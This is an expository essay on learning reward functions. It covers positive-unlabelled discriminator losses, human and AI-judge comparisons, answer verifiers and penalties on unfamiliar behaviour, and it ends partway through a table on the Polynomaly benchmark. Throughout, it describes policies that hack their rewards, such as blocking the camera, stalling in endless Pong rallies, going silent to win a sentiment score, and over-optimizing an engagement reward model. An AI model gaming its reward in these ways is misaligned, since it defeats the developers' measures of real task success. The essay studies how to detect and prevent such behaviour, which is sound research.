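Under the ordinary loss, a discriminator that rejects all of the policy's states scores 1.10 better than an accurate one. The gap is the same under the uncorrected PU loss, so the subtraction gives no protection once the discriminator can tell the policy's successes from the reference images, perhaps by the lighting. The correction shrinks the gap to 0.05, and the gap approaches zero as the scores become more confident. The correction therefore removes most of the incentive to reject good states, but it doesn't add any incentive to accept them.

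The tie between the first and third rows is a more basic difficulty. The loss fixes roughly how many of the policy's states should score highly, but not which ones. Xu and Denil acknowledge that this choice is left to "the inductive bias of the classifier", meaning its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others. Neural networks usually give similar images similar scores, so a book in one of the photographed slots will probably keep a high score. A book in the third slot may not keep one, but a book held up to the lens so that it looks like a filled shelf probably will.

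### What happened on Xu and Denil's tasks

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks and ran every method five times. A two-legged figure had to walk, a robot arm had to lift a toy banana, and the same arm had to stack one cube on another. The discriminators worked from camera images, but the policy received object and joint positions directly, so that differences in results would come from the reward.

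The first experiments applied the PU loss to GAIL. On the walking task, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. GAIL with heavily altered training images (random crops, flips and colour changes) did better, and the corrected PU version learned faster still and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the GAIL discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version did much better than GAIL but did not fully solve the task.

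A check on the lifting task shows that the GAIL discriminator had gone wrong by memorizing particular demonstrations. Xu and Denil kept some demonstrations out of training. As training went on, the GAIL discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes, although it still accepted every demonstration it had trained on. The PU discriminator accepted all the held-out demonstrations throughout, and both discriminators rejected held-out failures.

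The second application starts with a reward model trained on attempts whose true rewards are known. The discriminator estimates where that reward model is reliable. The annotated states are the positives, and the policy's states are unlabelled. The policy receives the predicted reward if the discriminator's output D is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. "Positive" therefore means the predicted reward can be trusted, so a state that the reward model correctly scores as a failure is also positive.

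Xu and Denil compared this with a version that counted all the policy's states as unreliable (presumed negatives). On stacking, the two made similar progress at first. Then the version with presumed negatives levelled off and declined, while the corrected PU version went on to reach the best possible performance. On lifting, the PU version did about as well as training on the true reward. The learned reward there was too high without a discriminator and too low with presumed negatives.

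The PU version also cut off the reward when the policy exploited it by blocking the camera with the arm or moving the gripper out of the picture. So on these tasks, developers didn't have to treat the policy's states as failures to stop reward hacking. But the blocked-camera images were easy to reject because they looked unlike any annotated image. A genuine success that looked just as unfamiliar would probably have lost its reward too.

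In a final test on lifting, Xu and Denil changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table, so that the background alone was enough to distinguish the training data from the policy's states. Treating the policy's states as negatives should work badly here, since the discriminator can reach a low loss without learning anything about the task. The PU versions did better in both applications, and the one built on a reward model stayed close to the best possible performance.

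### Nobody knows η, and it moves

This approach depends on η, a number that developers have to guess. On lifting, Xu and Denil found that a low η made the discriminator classify everything as a failure and a high η made it classify everything as a success. A value of 0.5 gave the best discriminator and policy on that task, but they used 0.7 for stacking, and for walking they used 0.25 with GAIL and 0.5 with the reward model.

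A short calculation accounts for the pattern. Write η̂ for the assumed share and η for the true one, and suppose again that the policy's successes and the reference examples get the same score x. The terms of the PU loss that involve x are

−η̂·log x − (η − η̂)·log(1 − x).

If the assumed share of successes, η̂, is below the true share, η, the loss on a success is smallest when its score x is η̂/η. Even perfect successes therefore score below 0.5 when η̂ is less than half of η. If η̂ is above η, the method subtracts more than the policy's successes contributed. The difference can then reach its floor while many failures still have high scores, and the loss no longer pushes those scores down.

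If η̂ stays fixed at 0.5 while the policy improves, the formula gives a success a score close to 1 at η = 0.5, 0.67 at η = 0.75, and 0.5 at η = 1. An ordinary discriminator would give 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5. So a fixed guess helps most in the middle of training and, in the ideal case, gives no advantage once every state is a success. In practice, the pool usually contains old failures, which keep η below 1. Xu and Denil concede that treating η as a constant isn't strictly correct, and suggest a schedule or a running estimate.

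They also report that, with η̂ = 0.5, the discriminator ended up classifying about half the policy's states on lifting as successes. This is weak evidence that half of them really were, because the loss steers the discriminator toward the assumed share. Choosing η̂ by trial and error also requires measuring how well each resulting policy performs, which is easy in a simulator with a known reward but hard on the tasks for which developers need a learned one.

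Newer PU classifiers may reduce the guesswork. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) trains a general-purpose classifier entirely on synthetic datasets, varying the share of negatives in the unlabelled pool from 10% to 90% so that the classifier can handle very different pools. The classifier was not designed to supply rewards, where training pushes the policy to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

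### A pool that stays still

The moving share stops being a problem if the policy's states come from a fixed archive. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case called ORIL. It learns a reward by contrasting demonstrations with a store of unlabelled robot attempts, uses it to score every recorded state, and then trains a policy on the scored recordings without running the robot again. The policy can't find new exploits while it trains, which makes this an easier setting for PU learning. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the same corrected loss on recorded data. Both papers use it because calling every unlabelled state negative penalizes the successes among them.

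Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every task. For four simulated robot-arm tasks, they had 8,000 recorded attempts each and reported that about a quarter succeeded, which would make 0.5 about twice the true proportion. However, they used each successful attempt as a demonstration with probability 1/16 and ended up with between 161 and 298 demonstrations per task. This implies that roughly a third to 60% of attempts succeeded, so 0.5 may have been closer to the true proportion than the reported figure suggests.

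The scores below are averages over three runs on two of the four tasks, sliding an object and stacking a banana. An attempt lasts 400 steps and earns one point for each step on which the task is solved.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every demonstration state, 0 for every other state | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, with unlabelled states as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
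| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The top row applies the presumption most strictly, since it has no classifier to generalize from demonstrations to similar states. Learning a reward helped much more than switching to the PU loss on the slide task, while the two steps helped about equally on the banana task. The learned rewards in the second row already had some protection against memorizing, including altered images and a reward model trained on only half of the unlabelled attempts.

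Żołna and colleagues also doubled the archives for four other tasks by adding poor attempts, which lowered the true share of good behaviour while η̂ stayed at 0.5. Performance rose by 10% on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Copying all the recorded behaviour always worked less well with the added data. PU rewards can evidently tolerate a fair amount of error in η, though not on every task.

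### Tests by other researchers

In their large comparison of design choices for adversarial imitation, Orsini and colleagues treated the PU loss as one of several regularizers, which are techniques to keep a discriminator from overfitting. Averaged over ten tasks, the PU loss did worse than the best regularizer, spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs. Standard techniques such as dropout and weight decay did nearly as well as spectral normalization.

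Part of the gap came from tuning. The PU loss worked much better when the discriminator's learning rate was at least a hundred times lower than the policy's best rate, but most runs used higher rates. When Orsini and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each regularizer and ran 30 repetitions, the four easiest tasks needed little or no regularization. Spectral normalization was among the best regularizers on all but two of the tasks where regularization helped. The PU loss did better on those two, which were opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand.

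Those were also the only two tasks with human demonstrations. People pause, vary their speed and stop when they think they are done, while the policy in these experiments could only produce episodes of a fixed length. A discriminator could therefore tell the policy's episodes from the human ones however well the policy did the task, which is the situation the PU loss is meant for. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations failed, which would mean that not all the reference examples were positives.

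In their experiments, an assumed share of 0.7, higher than Xu and Denil's 0.5 for lifting, worked well on most tasks. The correction helped on the walking and running tasks, but the uncorrected loss did much better on the robot-hand tasks.

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* reports a harsher test, in which PURL and a PU version of ORIL (both with η = 0.5) received 200 examples of finished states and no demonstrations of how to reach them. Neither made any progress on moving an object between bins or on hammering. VICE made none either, so the result is weak evidence about which way of labelling is better. It does show that fixing the labels is not enough when the reward gives too little guidance on the way to success.

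### Keeping the negatives and changing the weights

The alternative in that paper, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier C on state-action pairs. The positives are pairs that lead to success later, and the negatives are all pairs in the policy's experience, including successful ones. To correct for the successes among the negatives, the method weights positives by the overall probability of success and negatives by 1.

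Take a pair from which success follows with probability P. By Bayes' rule, the weighted positives occur P times as often at that pair as the negatives do. The ideal classifier therefore gives

C = P/(1 + P), and so C/(1 − C) = P.

A pair that always leads to success gets C = 0.5, and one that leads to success a quarter of the time gets C = 0.2. The score of 0.5 for a certain success is correct throughout training because the weight on the positives grows with the number of successes among the negatives. In an ordinary discriminator, the same score would be a sign of trouble.

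The method can't directly sample pairs that will lead to success, so it builds them up from the examples. It trains C toward 1 on the success examples. On each recorded step, it trains C toward 0 with weight 1 and toward 1 with weight γw, where w is C/(1 − C) at the following step and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A step therefore counts more as a positive when C is higher at the following step, and credit spreads backward from the examples.

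The paper says that this removes the need to estimate how often the policy succeeds, which would avoid PURL's main difficulty. However, the derivation in the appendix multiplies the examples' term by the overall frequency of success, and the final loss omits this factor. For a fixed set of recordings, the omission multiplies every estimated probability by the same constant, so it doesn't change which action looks best, but C/(1 − C) is no longer a probability of success. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated in practice.

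The method also needs an assumption about where the examples came from. If a person tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor, the method rates the high shelf above a lower one, even if both are fine. When the policy collects new data as it trains, the classifier's score drops for any success that the policy visits often. In a small navigation test with two groups of goals, this drop led the policy to visit both groups, when it had previously gone only to the nearer one. That variety is useful if the developer wants it, but it comes from the same fall in reward for repeated success that treating states as unlabelled was meant to avoid.

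The method beat every rival method on all seven robot tasks that used direct measurements of the robot and objects, including several on which no rival made any progress. The weights can't account for all of the gain, because the method also learns long-run value directly, without a separate reward, and looks ten steps ahead.

### Unlabelled answers and known failures

Researchers have begun to apply the unlabelled view to language models. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) trains a small model using one answer per prompt from a larger teacher. It treats the student's answers as an unlabelled pool, whereas the distillation method of Chi and colleagues, described earlier, always ranks them below the teacher's. The student scores its own answers, with the teacher's answer as a guide, and training shifts it toward the ones that score higher.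 A good answer can therefore become more likely even if it differs from the teacher's. But it matters more here which states keep a high score, because the model being trained also does the scoring and may miss the errors it tends to make.

Xu and Denil suggest, but did not test, a way to narrow that choice while keeping the unlabelled pool. If developers can collect some definite failures, the loss can use known successes, known failures and the unlabelled rest. A few pictures of a blocked camera, or of a book held up to the lens, would break the tie between the first and third rows of the table of discriminators, but a person or an automatic test would first have to confirm that they show failures.

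## The case for checking a state before labelling it

Presuming failure and leaving states unlabelled both depend on a guess about the success share η, because nobody has judged the states the policy reaches. A person could instead judge some of them. Training pushes the policy toward a small set of high-scoring states, so checking a few of those might correct most of the errors that matter, whatever η is. If so, checking would work better than any rule that treats every state alike.

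### Asking about the highest-scoring state

Singh and colleagues added such checks to VICE in their robot experiments. In the combined method, VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), the system periodically shows a person the camera image that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether the task is complete. In the book-shelving task, the system asked a question every 250 steps, or about every two and a half minutes. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need less than 13 minutes to answer the 75 questions, compared with more than 50 hours to label every state.

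Singh and colleagues designed this rule to catch exploits. They also tried a standard approach, asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but it worked less well. They reasoned that the classifier doesn't need to be accurate everywhere, as long as it doesn't give high scores to failures.

In VICE-RAQ, however, a "no" answer doesn't affect training, because VICE already uses every visited state as a negative example. A "yes" adds the image to the success examples, so a rule designed to catch exploits helps only when it finds a success. The confirmed success also stays in the pool from which VICE draws its negatives, so the classifier can see the same image under both labels.

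The double label does limited damage. Suppose 20 "yes" answers confirm books in the third slot, the one missing from the original 80 photographs, and that 10% of the robot's recorded states show a book there. The third slot then makes up 20% of the success examples. An ideal discriminator would score it 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67, up from 0. Removing those states from the negative pool would raise the score to 1, but most of the improvement comes from the "yes" answers.

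Getting the system to show the person the third slot is harder. A novel success tends to score low, and the system asks the person only about the top-scoring state in each interval. If the robot also reaches a photographed slot during that interval, the person will probably see that placement instead.

The table shows the percentage of successful trials on the real robot, with ten trials per task. "Questions only" is a version without VICE's automatic negatives. The only states it adds to the classifier's original training data are those a person has judged, so in this version a "no" does affect training.

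| Task | Questions | Classifier trained once | Questions only | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shelving a book | 75 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

These results support checking, but they don't show that a few judgements work better than a blanket rule. Judgements alone did better than VICE on the mug task and worse on the book task. Combining the two did at least as well as either alone on every task. In the book task, the judgements covered only 0.4% of the states the robot visited, and the classifier apparently needed some label for the rest.

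With ten trials, luck could explain part of the rise from 60% to 100% on the bookshelf, but not the rise from 0% to 100% on the mug. Results on simulated tasks were similar. On opening a cabinet door, VICE with questions succeeded almost every time in all five training runs, while VICE alone and questions alone each failed in some runs.

It is less clear that the choice of questions produced the gain. Singh and colleagues note that VICE overfits when success examples are scarce, and they had only 80 per task. If every answer in the book task had been "yes", the number of success examples would have nearly doubled. The experiments didn't test VICE with a few dozen extra photographs taken in advance, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having more success examples.

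### Fresh comparisons in every round

For language models, the usual check is to have a judge compare two of the policy's own answers. Training then raises the score of the answer the judge prefers, whereas some methods always rank the policy's answer as the worse one. A good answer can still lose, but only to one the judge liked more.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach with video clips one or two seconds long. People could prefer either clip in a pair, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers collected comparisons throughout training, at a gradually falling rate. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.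 Comparisons could also teach behaviour that had no reference examples. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

More recently, Wolf and colleagues measured what repeated retraining adds by running four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the policy's true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, quality at the same distance was much higher. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

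The best version trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor were hard to correct. In one version that never restarted the policy, average true quality didn't recover in the third or fourth round, even with an updated reward model. New labels can correct a reward model without undoing what the policy learned from the old one.

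How often to update matters too. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind in four ways:

- They collected all the comparisons on the starting policy's answers.
- They retrained after every 25,600 comparisons.
- They updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64.
- They updated after every 64 and also chose which answers to compare.

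The last version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the first achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure is an extrapolation.

To choose a comparison, they sampled 16 answers to a prompt, had 100 small networks predict the winner of each possible pair, and asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about a comment's sentiment, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would be uninformative, but comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be useful. Asking about uncertain cases worked here, although Singh and colleagues had found it worked poorly for their robot. One likely reason is that the language model's judge had to teach the reward model what good answers look like in general, whereas the robot's judge mainly had to catch exploits. Christiano and colleagues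 also chose pairs by disagreement and found that doing so hurt performance on some tasks.

Frequent updates alone were not enough. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse partway through training, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

The longest record with real people comes from Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chat apps, with reward models trained on refreshed human comparisons. Before launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. The reward models' estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%, so they consistently overstated the progress.

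After launch, the company tested eight versions on users for a week each, and seven increased engagement. Version 11 raised the share of users who engaged by about 4.5% and the amount of engagement per active user by 18.2%. Version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Version 12 barely changed the share of users who engaged and lowered engagement per active user by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues blame version 12's result on over-optimization. The reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% of the time on internal testers' prompts. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. New labels at the start of a round evidently don't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model before the round ends. The successes are also hard to credit to the labels alone, since the company changed its training data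 and methods along the way. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality.

Researchers can also retrain a reward model on fresh outputs without any judge. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model at every step, treating the answer it scores highest for each prompt as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. They also give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. Together, these changes raised the policy's win rate on a standard chat test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But if the highest-scored answer is an exploit, this method labels it the better one. This presumption is the opposite of GAIL's, and only an outside judgement could correct it.

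### Rechecking only the rejections

Even tasks with an answer key may need human judges. When developers train language models on mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier usually compares the final answer with the key. It gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, including correct answers that it fails to recognize.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a verifier's rejections are wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a widely used verifier rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The researchers counted a rejected answer as correct only if two larger language models both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

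Of the rejections, 38.5% were wrong, and these wrong rejections made up less than 9% of all the model's answers. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes them as false negatives in over 38% of the model's responses. The true share of wrong rejections could be somewhat higher, because the hand check covered only answers that both reviewers accepted, and the reviewers may have missed other correct answers.

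Among the rejected answers, η, as defined earlier, is at least about 0.385. Counting them all as failures still does less harm than counting them all as correct, unless suppressing a correct answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rewarding a wrong one. But many of the wrong rejections are easy to recognize. The most common causes were words in the answer or the key, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

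The two reviewers were too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do the same job. The rule-based verifier still checks each answer first, and any answer it accepts keeps its reward. TinyV receives only the rejected answers, along with the problem and the answer key, and outputs "True" or "False". If it outputs "True", the reward changes from 0 to 1. Using TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training.

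The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models after training on 5,000 problems with and without TinyV.

| Test | General model, rules only | General model, TinyV | Maths model, rules only | Maths model, TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

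The clearest gains are on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to match by rule. On the other three tests, the changes are small or mixed. The training problems had also produced false negatives before, so an ordinary set would probably benefit less. However, the rule-based verifier graded the other three tests and may have rejected correct answers there too.

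### Proofs that a program can check

Checking is most thorough in formal mathematics. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step. It doesn't compare the proof with reference examples, so an unexpected result can pass as easily as a familiar one.

A November 2026 result on matrix multiplication illustrates this. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

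A judge who scored results by how well they fit expert opinion would have marked down OpenAI's result that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4. The proof is formal, so readers need to trust only the checking program and a short formal statement of the theorem. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, independently rebuilt the proof and ran it through two checking programs, which both accepted it. Mathematicians have also proved by other means that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026) presents an explicit method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

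The rest of OpenAI's collection shows why the check matters. In October, the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a formal version, after someone found a sign error.

Even a formal proof check covers only what the formal statement includes. Maier points out that the Lean version of the matrix theorem leaves out division, which the written theorem allows, and doesn't verify the written theorem's exact constant. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, but someone had to work that out. A failed check is also weak evidence that a theorem is false, because the proof may only have a gap. If developers give zero reward to every proof that fails, they still count some good work as failure.

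### What checks cost and what they miss

Few tasks have a checker like Lean's, and without one, labels can cost more than the computation they guide. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computer. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A long report or a large program takes far longer to assess, and Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing answers will become too difficult for people as models improve. They suggest having an AI explain why one answer is better and asking a person to check the explanation.

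Both their study and the one by Wolf and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges, then used the same model to score the final policy. If that model overrated some kind of answer, the policy could learn to produce it and the results would still look like improvement. Human judges are also less consistent than a reward model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Their agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human labels, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

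Judges can miss a success because they aren't looking for it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the matrix paper also contained the first proof that circuits for the basic task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication. A formal check could confirm the steps, but a person had to see that they settled a question open since the 1970s.

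Checkers can also be fooled. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add false positives but not remove them. A policy trained on its verdicts gets full reward for every wrong answer TinyV accepts, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be easy to fool. Developers could limit this by sending a sample of the overturned rejections to the larger reviewers, or to people, during training. That would catch tricks the policy uses often, but a rare one could go unnoticed until training made it common.

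## The case for penalizing unusual behaviour in proportion to doubt

Training often has to act on a state before anyone can check it, because the answer may be too long to read or its harm may appear too late. The best available sign of trouble may then be the state's distance from behaviour that people already trust. The learned reward is most reliable near that behaviour, so developers can keep using it but lower it as their doubt grows. A slightly unusual state then loses much less reward than a very strange one, whereas GAIL labels both as the policy's.

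Developers can measure doubt by distance from a trusted policy, by disagreement among several reward models, or by how unusual one reward model's internal representation of a state is. A good but unfamiliar output gets a different penalty under each measure.

### Distance from a trusted policy

Under the KL penalty, which keeps training close to the starting policy π₀, the policy that does best is

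π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting policy is 10,000 times less likely to give a brilliant answer than an ordinary one. The trained policy will give both equally often if the brilliant answer scores 9.2β higher, since log 10,000 is about 9.2. So an unusual answer needs a higher score to overcome the penalty, but the penalty rules it out only if π₀ gives it zero probability.

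Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how the price should depend on doubt. Suppose the learned reward has correlation ρ with the true reward on the states that a trusted policy visits. If a new policy visits only states that the trusted policy sometimes visits, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how far the new policy's states have moved from the trusted policy's. With ρ = 0.8, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations on the learned reward is sure to gain at least 1 on the true reward if χ² is 4. If χ² is 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5 and the guarantee is gone, although the policy may still be better. A lower correlation makes the same movement cost more.

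A χ² penalty punishes rare states much more heavily than a KL penalty does. For a state that the new policy visits 1,000 times as often as the trusted one, the main term is about 6.9 under KL and 1,000 under χ². The heavier penalty stops more exploits, but it also discourages the policy far more from visiting rare states that are good.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares actions or states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step, so that its actions stay close to the trusted policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the states reached. They train a discriminator to tell the two policies' states apart, much as GAIL does, but use its output only to set the size of the penalty.

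The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty of each kind at its best strength. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Learned or hand-written proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on states or state-action pairs | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
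| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented a disaster in every case. With the penalty on states, the policy also achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in traffic, 86% in insulin treatment and 21% in the pandemic. The penalty doesn't account for all of the shortfall in the pandemic, because the proxy there leaves out the political cost of restrictions. All three figures are favourable because they come from the best penalty strength, and picking it requires knowing the true reward.

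### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

For language models, the trusted policy is usually a network trained to imitate people. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything people would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that if the imitator is an idealized Bayesian, then after any simple event that has never happened before, a policy can pursue near-maximal reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator small. The bound on this divergence depends on how briefly the event and the goal can be described, and more human data raises the safe limit on divergence extremely slowly.

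They also trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The whole conversation had a KL budget of 20 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Early in the conversation, the model used much of this budget to switch to silence. The student then fell silent too, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. After that, staying silent used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5 preferred the trained model's conversations to the original model's only 11% of the time, and halving the budget raised this to 15%.

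A KL penalty can be small for a simple exploit and larger for a good new idea that takes many unusual words to express. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that severe over-optimization is routine even under strict KL limits.

An overconfident reference causes the opposite problem. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a test with a reference policy that reached 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers reduced its uncertainty over actions, the KL term exploded, and training slowed or failed. There was still plenty of room to improve, but the penalty for almost any departure from the reference had become too large.

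### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can instead train several reward models and use

μ − λσ²,

where μ is their average score for an answer, σ² is the variance of their scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the models recognize the quality of an unfamiliar answer, it loses nothing, however far it is from the starting policy's answers. If only some of them do, it loses reward.

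The choice of λ is often trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more general rule by imagining an adversary who can shift belief toward low scores but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting reward is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

This approaches the average score as β grows very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

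Suppose eight reward models give an answer 2 points and two give it 0, for an average of 1.6. With β = 1, the general rule gives 1.18 and the bell-curve formula gives 1.24. With β = 0.1, they give 0.16 and −1.96, so the bell-curve formula puts the answer far below the lowest individual score. Such a heavy penalty does little harm if the two low scores are right because the answer is an exploit, but if they are wrong because it is a new kind of good answer, the eight correct scores count for almost nothing.

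The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%, so much of the penalty can be noise. Bukharin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary answers, which is another reason for caution. Like their adversary, the penalty misses errors that all the models share.

### Outliers inside a reward model

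Measuring distance inside a reward model can, in principle, ignore differences that don't affect quality. Miao and colleagues train their reward model, InfoRM, to keep information that helps predict which answer people prefer and to discard the rest. During training, the policy receives

r − γ · √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)),

where s is the model's internal representation of the answer, m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted model's answers, and γ sets the strength. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance introduced earlier. New wording need not increase it, but new content might.

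This restricts the policy less than a KL penalty, which penalizes unlikely words even when the meaning is ordinary. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred answers from the version trained with the new penalty in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and answers from the version trained with a KL penalty in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. The rest were ties.

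The evidence linking outliers to exploits covers only familiar exploits, because Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify hacked answers by checking them against a list of known faults, such as excessive caution, repetition and straying off topic. They also found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not reliably hacked answers, so the method depends on InfoRM having learned the right features.

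Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. The network's error should be larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract it from the reward. They used the reduced reward to choose among 512 answers to each question, without training the language model further. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

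| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, picking the most ordinary answer worked better than using the reward model at all. This is good evidence for distrusting unusual answers when the reward model is weak. But the small network had learned from answers to school maths problems, and it responded partly to their format. In one example, a short correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first out of 1,000. A correct answer in an unfamiliar format could just as easily have fallen. Yu and colleagues criticize penalties on a whole distribution for blocking better answers that are slightly unfamiliar. Their own method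 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A detector trained on exploits doesn't penalize answers just for being unfamiliar. Beigi and colleagues train an Auditor against a Hacker policy, and the Auditor lowers the reward for answers that look like the Hacker's exploits. An unfamiliar answer that doesn't resemble those exploits keeps its reward, whether it is a good answer or a new kind of exploit.

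### Polynomaly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether distance from trusted behaviour reveals reward hacking. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in the traffic and pandemic simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. One of them labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

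A detector gets one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not maximal reward. It runs the unknown policy and repeatedly measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same state, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance. The detector's score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run.

The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

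| Flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
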